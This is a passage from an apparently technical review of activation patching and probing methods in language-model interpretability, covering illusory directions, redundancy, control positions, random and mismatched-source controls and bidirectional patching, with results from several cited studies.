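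| What the patch replaces | Logit difference lost (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's internal values | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual-stream state | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

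The MLP as a whole contributes nothing to the task, yet patching one direction within it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of this effect depends on the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction therefore seems to exist because the MLP lies between the heads that send the signal and the heads that receive it, regardless of what the MLP has learned.

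They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. A signal can bypass an MLP because the MLP is a side branch, so a patch inside it can add a second signal to the real one. A signal can't bypass the residual stream at a position in the same way, since every layer's contribution to that position goes through it. They also found no direction in the layer 8 residual stream that all later components ignore.

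For a split word the argument holds only in part, because later positions can also read the word's other subwords.

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. They interpret the excess as an effect that the network does not normally produce. They also point out that the patch moves the state no further than a whole-state patch would, so checking the size of the change won't reveal the problem.

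Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the term "illusion". They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, and they attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network supports part of this objection because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its coordinates can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues therefore need the further assumption that the MLP and the residual stream should be treated as separate parts of the model, which seems reasonable for GPT-2.

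A probe's direction is probably less likely to include a dormant direction than one trained to change the output. A probe is trained to predict labels, and a dormant direction doesn't vary with the label, so including it would do little to improve the probe's predictions. The more common problem with a probe's direction is likely to be that patching it doesn't change the output.

### When one direction has no effect

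Jiang's example of redundancy, a state that holds the same value twice, also applies to patching. Suppose the source state is (1, 1), the target state is (0, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. Patching only the probed direction then produces (1, 0). If the later layers read the second number, the output stays the same, even though the model uses the property that the probe detects.

Testing only one probed direction can lead to the wrong conclusion, because removing it may have a much smaller effect than removing every direction a probe can find. Jiang trained five kinds of small network on two tasks that require tracking a running result, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of ones so far. Removing one probed direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing directions repeatedly, until probes did much worse or failed,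 reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task.

In the tenth combination, one trained network still solved the task after Jiang removed 23 directions and a new probe could no longer beat chance. This is much better evidence that the network did not use the information, although some of it might have remained in a non-linear form.

Jiang also describes one reason for null results. Researchers often rescale each number in the state before training a probe, so that all the numbers vary equally. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale gives extra weight to numbers that hardly vary. In one pretrained model, the states varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so removing it changed the states very little.

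The corresponding check in a patching experiment is to calculate what share of the squared difference between the two states lies along $w$. In the two-number example, $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ is 50 and $(w \cdot \Delta)^2$ is 25, so the patch copies half of the squared difference. If the share is close to zero, a null result may only mean that the patch hardly changed the state. But a patch with a small share can still have a large effect, because later layers can be very sensitive to one direction.

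Later parts of the model may also compensate for a change. Che and Li mention earlier studies in which experimenters disabled some attention heads and others took over, and suggest this could explain part of Llama's low removal score.

Their experiment on refusals shows that removal at a single position can be misleading. At one token and layer in Gemma, changing the activation's value along a "refusal direction" from its average for answers to its average for refusals raised the refusal rate by 29 points. The reverse change lowered the rate by only 6 points, while deleting the direction at all positions and layers lowered it by 45. The model clearly depends on this direction, but one token in one layer holds only a small part of the signal it uses.

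Finally, the probe may read the property along a different direction from the one the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively and studied its "True" and "False" responses. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each.

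The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100. This overlap is small, though far larger than expected by chance. Tiwari and colleagues then removed different sets of features from the state and counted how many answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probed direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features that rank high on both lists | 12.1 |
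| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8 |
| 16 random features | 0.7 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe had about half the effect of removing the shared ones, although it changed the probe's score about three times as much. The probed direction therefore combines components that strongly affect the model's answer with others that affect it weakly, and patching only that direction changes them all in fixed proportions.

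The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%.

It is also unclear how much of the effect has to do with truth. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate. Removing the features may mostly make the model more likely to answer "False" to any statement. Patching between true and false statements would be a better test, because the predicted change then goes in both directions.

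The same study shows that "the probed direction" may not be well defined. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Each classified at least 98% of the training statements correctly, but the 30 features with the largest weights depended heavily on the penalty. The sets from the probes with the strongest penalty and no penalty had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical sets.

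Patching along one probe's direction could work while patching along another's fails, even if both probes are equally accurate. Repeating the patch with several equally accurate probes would reveal this. The weights of a probe trained on pooled subword states are even less certain to suit the state at a single subword.

To strengthen a null result, the experimenter can collect all the directions that Jiang's repeated removal procedure removes and replace them in a single patch. If this patch has no effect while a whole-state patch on the same pairs does, redundancy among linear directions is unlikely to explain the null result.

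Adding directions makes a positive result less informative, because the patch copies more unrelated information and becomes more like a whole-state patch. It also doesn't prevent the patch from activating dormant pathways, since Makelov and colleagues found a slightly stronger illusion with 100 directions than with one.

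## Control positions and what they rule out

A patch can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the property a probe reads. Experimenters check for this by patching a *control position*, where the hypothesis predicts no effect, or by copying a different activation into the original position.

### Four artefacts

In an *indexing error*, the code reads or writes the wrong position, layer or run. *General disruption* means that any large change to the state would have altered the output. In a *context mismatch*, the copied state is normal but conflicts with its new context, as when a state formed after "steep" is placed in a sentence that contains "local" instead. An *unrelated difference* is information other than the property under test, such as the spelling of a name, that the later layers use.

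| Artefact | Control | Result if the artefact is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing error | Copy the target's own state | Effect of exactly 0 |
| Indexing error | Patch the last position after the last layer | Effect of exactly 1 |
| General disruption | Make a random change of equal size, or copy a state from a different item | No movement towards the source's answer |
| Context mismatch | Copy the same word, with the same property value, from another context | Answer stays the same |
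| Unrelated difference | Use a source that shares the target's property value but differs in other ways | Answer stays the same |

A control position can help with the first two artefacts, but only if the two runs have different states there.

### Positions before the first difference

Let $d$ be the first position at which the source and target texts have different tokens. At every earlier position $i$ the starting vectors are equal. Suppose the states at all positions before $d$ are still equal after layer $l-1$. Attention at position $i$ reads only positions up to $i$, and the MLP reads only position $i$, so layer $l$ adds the same vectors in both runs. By induction,

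$$h_i^{(l)}(x_s) = h_i^{(l)}(x_t) \quad \text{for every } i < d \text{ and every layer } l$$

A patch at a position before the first changed token overwrites a state with an identical copy, so the output can't change, whether the model is trained or has random weights. The output would stay the same even in a model so fragile that any real change at that position would ruin the output, so this control provides no evidence about whether patching itself disrupts the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) calls such patches pointless and leaves those positions out of its search.

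Control positions in an opening that both texts share can catch some coding errors. If a program writes a state one position too late, or reads from one layer and writes to another, the output will usually change. But the control misses some errors, such as the swapped token positions that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in CausalGym. Positions in a shared opening are the same in both texts, so the control would still have shown zero effect.

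This problem is easy to overlook when words are split into subwords. An experimenter who patches "lder" into "od", to turn "food" into "folder", might choose the first subword, "fo", as the control. If the text before "fo" is the same in both runs, its state is also the same, so patching it changes nothing and the null result is uninformative.

A model's architecture can also guarantee a null result. In Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, as You, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. From layer 23 onwards, later computation uses only the state at the last position, so patching an earlier word in those layers has no effect, whether it is the tested word or a control.

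### The instruction study

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) used a control of the guaranteed kind. They studied three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to find the layer by which a model has read an instruction and begun to carry it out.

One prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", then asks for the value of the field "glyph". The source prompt names "fruit" instead, so the answer changes from "sigma" to "orange". Other prompts ask which of two people wanted to go to a certain place, or for the first or last letter of a word. Another set chains two of these tasks. The source and target prompts differ only in the instruction's keyword, and the keywords occupy the same token positions.

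Pola and Balasubramanian patched the keyword's states one layer at a time and measured the flip rate. The rate was high in the early layers and fell to near zero after a layer they call the onset, which they located by fitting a curve with a single step. Chaining two tasks did not move the onset to a later layer. Any different-word design nearly guarantees high flip rates in the early layers, so the finding is the layer at which the rate drops. By that layer, later positions have already received the information they use from the keyword.

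The control patched a matching number of tokens from the content, which is the same in both prompts, and the flip rate was zero at every layer. It was meant to isolate flips caused by token position, general attention patterns or the scale of the activations. But in all six pairs of example prompts in the paper's appendix, the content comes before the keyword, so the control states were identical in the two runs and the flip rate had to be zero. This doesn't undermine the onset, but it leaves the experiment without a working control for disruption.

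Their prompts contain better candidate control positions in the formatting instruction after the keyword, "Final answer only: one word". Those tokens are the same in both prompts, but their states can differ because attention can bring in information about the keyword.

They also patched the last token before the answer. Patching this token after the last layer should reproduce the source's answer every time, so it is as useful a control as a position where patching should fail. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the flip rate there rose after the onset and peaked below the rates for the keyword. The sweep may have stopped short of the last layer, or the patched token may not have been the one from which the model predicts.

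### Choosing an informative control position

A null result at a control position counts as evidence only if the patch changes the activation there. The position must therefore be at or after the first difference between the texts. The comma that Ma and Rui patched in their rhyme experiment meets this condition because it follows the changed word.

The size of the change matters too. If $c$ is the control position and $w$ the tested one, the experimenter can report

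$$r = \frac{\lVert h_c^{(l)}(x_s) - h_c^{(l)}(x_t) \rVert}{\lVert h_w^{(l)}(x_s) - h_w^{(l)}(x_t) \rVert}$$

For a position before the inputs differ, $r$ is 0. If $r$ is 0.05, the control patch is a much smaller intervention than the one it is supposed to match, so a null result does little to rule out disruption. If $r$ is near 1, the comparison is fair, at least in size.

The control token should also be similar in type to the patched one. Models treat punctuation differently from nouns, and Busigin and Pinter's comparison with two-word sequences suggests that a subword depends far more on the token before it than a whole word does. So a whole word is a poor control for the last subword of a split word. If the experimenter patches all three subwords of a name, the control should be another word of three subwords.

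Finally, the hypothesis has to predict no effect at the control position, and this requirement is in tension with the one about size. When two texts differ in a single word, the state at a later, unchanged token can differ only because attention has carried information over from that word. The larger the difference at the control position, the more likely it is to include the information being tested.

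Adding a second, irrelevant difference between the sentences avoids this problem. For example, the source could be "The steep bank behind the church holds" and the target "The local bank behind the school holds". Patching "church" over "school" changes the state substantially, and both nouns are similar in type to "bank". The patch should have little effect on the preference between "water" and "money", which the experimenter can check without patching by replacing "school" with "church" in the target sentence and reading the output. However, part of the gap between the source and target outputs may now come from this second difference.

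Some studies use many control positions instead of one. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compares each tested region of Gemma 2 2B with 64 random choices of layer and token role per pair. A region passes only if its average effect exceeds the 95th percentile of the random choices by more than 0.05 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above their mean effect. In the main run, only the last prompt token at layers 7 and 8 passed, and only for one of the two kinds of question.

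That threshold depends on which positions are drawn at random. Patching at positions before the first token where the prompts differ has exactly zero effect, which lowers the threshold. Patching at the last position in late layers has an effect near 1, which raises it, possibly to a level that no real effect can exceed. It makes sense to exclude both before drawing.

### When a control position has an effect

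An effect at a control position may be an artefact, but attention may also have copied the word's information to that position, where later layers may read it. In that case, the control position is a second place where the model holds the information.

Mo and colleagues measured this next to drug names. In Meditron3, patching the first token after the name raised the probability of the predicted answer by at most 0.011, compared with 0.176 for the name's last subword. The effect peaked at layer 14 for the token after the name and at layer 4 for the last subword. Information that spreads from the name should arrive later, but there is no particular reason to expect an indexing error to produce an effect ten layers later. Patching the last token of the prompt had the largest effect, 0.273, at layer 25.

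The direction of the change in output also helps distinguish spread from disruption. If information has spread to the control position, patching there moves the output towards the source's answer. Disruption is more likely to lower the scores of both answers, or to favour the same answer whatever the source. The experimenter can also patch the word and the control position together. If the control position holds a copy of information that the model reads mainly from the word, patching both should have little more effect than patching the word alone.

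*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) includes such a test on a passage and the query that follows it. Patching the last twelve tokens of the passage moved the answer by 0.0007 to 0.0025, patching the query moved it by 0.0346, and patching both moved it by 0.0347. Patching the passage tokens evidently adds almost nothing to the effect of patching the query.

Because some spread is normal, a control effect of exactly zero is too strict a standard. What matters is how much larger the effect is at the word, and the experimenter should compute this within each matched pair:

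$$D_n = \left(y_{\text{word},n} - y_{\text{target},n}\right) - \left(y_{\text{control},n} - y_{\text{target},n}\right)$$

Suppose that in four pairs the patch on the word moves the logit difference by 5, 3, 2 and 6, and the patch on the control moves it by 2, 1, −1 and 3. The two sets overlap, and with four pairs a comparison of their averages would be imprecise. Subtracting the control effect from the word effect within each pair gives 3, 2, 3 and 3. This removes the variation that arises because the logit difference is easier to move in some pairs than in others.

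A significant effect at the word and a non-significant effect at the control do not show that the two effects differ. Effects of 2.1 and 1.8 standard errors, for example, fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold but may hardly differ.

### Copying the run's own state, or a random change

Controls that patch the same position but change what is patched in don't require finding a comparable token. The simplest replaces a state with itself. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports a related check, in which running the patching code without replacing anything gives exactly the unpatched probability.

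*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a conversation partner's expertise, uses two such checks. It adds the difference between two conversations' states to one of them and reads the result with a probe at the last layer. If the two conversations are the same, the difference is zero and so is the effect. If the patch is at the layer where the probe reads, the effect should be near 1 regardless of content. Together, the checks show that the code changes the output when, and only when, it should.

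Neither check tests for disruption, so researchers often add a random vector of the same length as the real difference. You et al. did so in a study of whether models ask for help, in which models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or pay to consult an expert. The researchers copied states at the cost figure and at the last position between two versions of the same question, for example one with a consultation cost and one without. They measured $m$, the log-probability of consulting minus that of the most likely answer.

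Leaving out an average over two orders of the answer labels, their adjusted effect is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\left(m_n^{\text{patch}} - m_n^{0,\text{patch}}\right) - \left(m_n^{\text{random}} - m_n^{0,\text{random}}\right)\right]$$

where $m^{0}$ is the output without any intervention, measured in the same batch as the intervention next to it. This is a paired difference, with the random change in the role of the control position. The separate baselines also remove small rounding differences between batches.

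The layers were chosen on 128 questions and tested on 512 others. The 36 comparisons covered three models, two positions (the cost figure and the last position), three contrasts and two sets of prompts. In 18 of them, patches in both directions had significant effects with the predicted signs. Introducing a cost had a reproducible effect at both positions in two of the three models. Describing the cost as a wait had a reproducible effect at the last position in all three models, but not at the cost figure. The null result at the cost figure is informative only if the changed wording comes before the figure.

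A random change is an easy control to beat. Suppose later layers respond to the state's component along one direction, and the random vector has length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ in a space of $k$ dimensions. Its component along that direction is typically about

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{k}}$$

In a state of 4,096 numbers, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically about 1/64 of the vector's length, or 1.6%. Most of a random change lands in directions that the later layers may ignore, while a difference between two real states does not. If a patch outperforms a random vector, the direction of the change matters, but many differences between real states would pass the same test.

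A random change is more likely to pass for a successful patch when success means restoring an answer that the model gives by default. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, took maths problems that two models solve correctly alone but get wrong inside a misleading prompt. When the misleading text was a puzzle, copying one state from the run on the plain problem restored the right answer in 47% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 39% for Llama-3-8B. For both models, the advantage over random noise stayed within a margin Tai had fixed beforehand. Anything that interrupts the effect of the misleading text may let the model return to the right answer.

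Tai also proves that results from the intended source alone can't show whether the effect depends on that source. Two models could respond identically to it at every layer, even if random noise works just as well in one and fails in the other, so the experimenter has to test random noise too.

### Copying from a different item

A state from an unrelated item is a more demanding control than noise, because the model really produces it. In the study of words with temporary new meanings, such as "small" defined as "big", Wang swapped the state at "big" and also tried taking all three patched states from another item, with 50 random pairings per model. The average normalised effect for these pairings ranged from −4.16 to −0.58 across the five models, and the best single pairing scored −0.30, whereas patches from the right item scored about 1.

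The separate logits are more revealing than the score. The table gives their average changes after patching all three positions. The "new" answer is the one the definition supports ("big"), and the "familiar" answer is the one that fits the usual meaning ("tiny").

| Model | New answer, right item | Familiar answer, right item | New answer, wrong item | Familiar answer, wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
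| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −3.13 | −12.68 | −5.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | −6.97 | −11.05 | −16.26 | −13.34 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −3.72 | −7.95 | −5.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | −1.78 | −5.60 | −15.69 | −7.40 |
| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −3.41 | −7.56 | −5.33 |

In every model, support for the familiar answer, "tiny", fell more when the patch came from the wrong item than when it came from the right one. An experimenter who recorded only this fall would have concluded that the mismatched patches worked better.

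The wrong item may have lowered the score by steering the model toward a different answer rather than by disrupting it. If its definition said "sad", the copied state may have led the model to answer "sad", which would lower both "big" and "tiny". Recording the logit of the wrong item's answer would show whether this happened. Either way, a mismatched patch is not a neutral baseline. Subtracting the wrong item's score of −4.16 from the right item's 0.99 would greatly exaggerate the right item's benefit, which already has a natural baseline at 0.

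### Copying from a source with the same value

The most specific controls vary everything except the tested property. If the source and target share the property's value, the patch should not change the answer. Darade and Thorat used this control when they varied only the number or only the base, and no answer changed. If two different sources share a value that the target lacks, both should change the answer in the same way.

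*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a promising result that fails the first of these tests. Removing five attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B damaged its arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the most important head's own output within the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied head outputs from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which looks like a transfer of "addition".

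When the source and target were different prompts that required the same computation, the source's answer rose by 1.338, which makes the paired comparison slightly negative. Other candidate answers also rose, so the heads seem to have carried general information about the source prompt. Quirke adds a control in which the source requires a different computation but has the same answer, to catch patches that only carry the answer across.

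Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the second prediction. The models had to complete three-token patterns of arbitrary words that followed either an ABA or an ABB rule. Wessel copied attention-head outputs from source prompts with ten examples into target prompts with one. In the matched condition, the target's example was also the last of the source's ten, so the patch might have carried particular words rather than the rule. The control used a source prompt with the same rule but entirely different words.

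The table shows accuracy on ABA patterns over 200 prompts. The "rule heads" are the heads that an earlier analysis linked to applying the rule at the position where the model answers.

| Model | No patch (%) | Rule heads, same words (%) | Rule heads, different words (%) | Random other heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
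| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, changing the words made no difference, which is good evidence that these heads carry the rule. In Gemma and Qwen, the source with different words produced 69% and 52% of the gain from the matched source, so the rest of the gain probably depends on the particular words. These patches replace only the outputs of selected heads, and replacing a whole state would transfer more word-specific information.

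Random heads lowered accuracy in Gemma and raised it by 7 points in Llama. With 200 prompts, that gain could be due to chance, but it could also be real, since ten examples improve the model's states outside the selected heads.

A source's answer can also match the predicted one by chance. *Gathered, Not Admitted* predicts a symbol for each patched run, and in 8 of 60 pairs this was also the source's own answer. Excluding those pairs barely changed the success rate at layer 39 (43.3% to 44.2%) but lowered it from 36.7% to 28.8% at layer 57. At layer 57, 7 of the 8 pairs had counted as successes, apparently because the patch was copying a finished answer.

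### Patching in both directions

If a patch pushes the model towards one answer regardless of content, patching in only one direction can make this look like success. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, guarded against this in models that take speech as input. They paired recordings that had the same or nearly the same words but different tones, such as happy and sad, and copied the state at the answer position from each recording into the other. A push that didn't depend on content would move the output the same way both times.

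The table gives the change in the log-odds of the answer "question", "happy" or "angry" for patches in a late layer. "Up" means the source had that tone, and "down" means the target had it. The last two columns come from patching every position at once.

| Model | Contrast | Answer position, up | Answer position, down | All positions, up | All positions, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | question/statement | +1.15 | −1.15 | +1.15 | −0.18 |
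| Qwen2.5-Omni | happy/sad | +3.23 | −3.17 | +1.12 | −1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | angry/neutral | +3.37 | −3.38 | +3.23 | −1.20 |
| Phi-4 | question/statement | +1.69 | −1.80 | +3.19 | +1.65 |
| Phi-4 | happy/sad | +1.00 | −1.08 | −0.10 | −2.89 |
| Phi-4 | angry/neutral | +0.54 | −0.47 | −0.37 | −0.46 |

At the answer position, the effects are nearly equal and opposite in every row, so a general push can't explain them. They could still come from something else that differs between the recordings, such as loudness.

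Peng and Nuchged added two controls. In one, they applied the same patch at layer 1, and it had almost no effect. They take this to show that swapping states does not by itself change the output. But the prompts end with the same words, and after so few layers the state at the answer position probably contains little information from the recording. If so, the two states were nearly identical, and this control has much the same weakness as the one in the instruction study.

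Patching all positions produced irregular results, from which Peng and Nuchged conclude that the effect is located at the answer position. This inference has a problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that replacing every state at a layer reproduces the source's output if the two inputs line up. If the log-odds are $m_A$ for one recording and $m_B$ for the other, the two patches should then change them by equal and opposite amounts, $m_A - m_B$ and $m_B - m_A$. But in Phi-4's question/statement row, both changes are positive.

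The most likely explanation is that the recordings differ in length, so states were copied into positions with a different role. If so, patching all positions gives little evidence about where the model holds tone, but it reveals an alignment problem that neither the layer-1 control nor the patch at the answer position could have detected.
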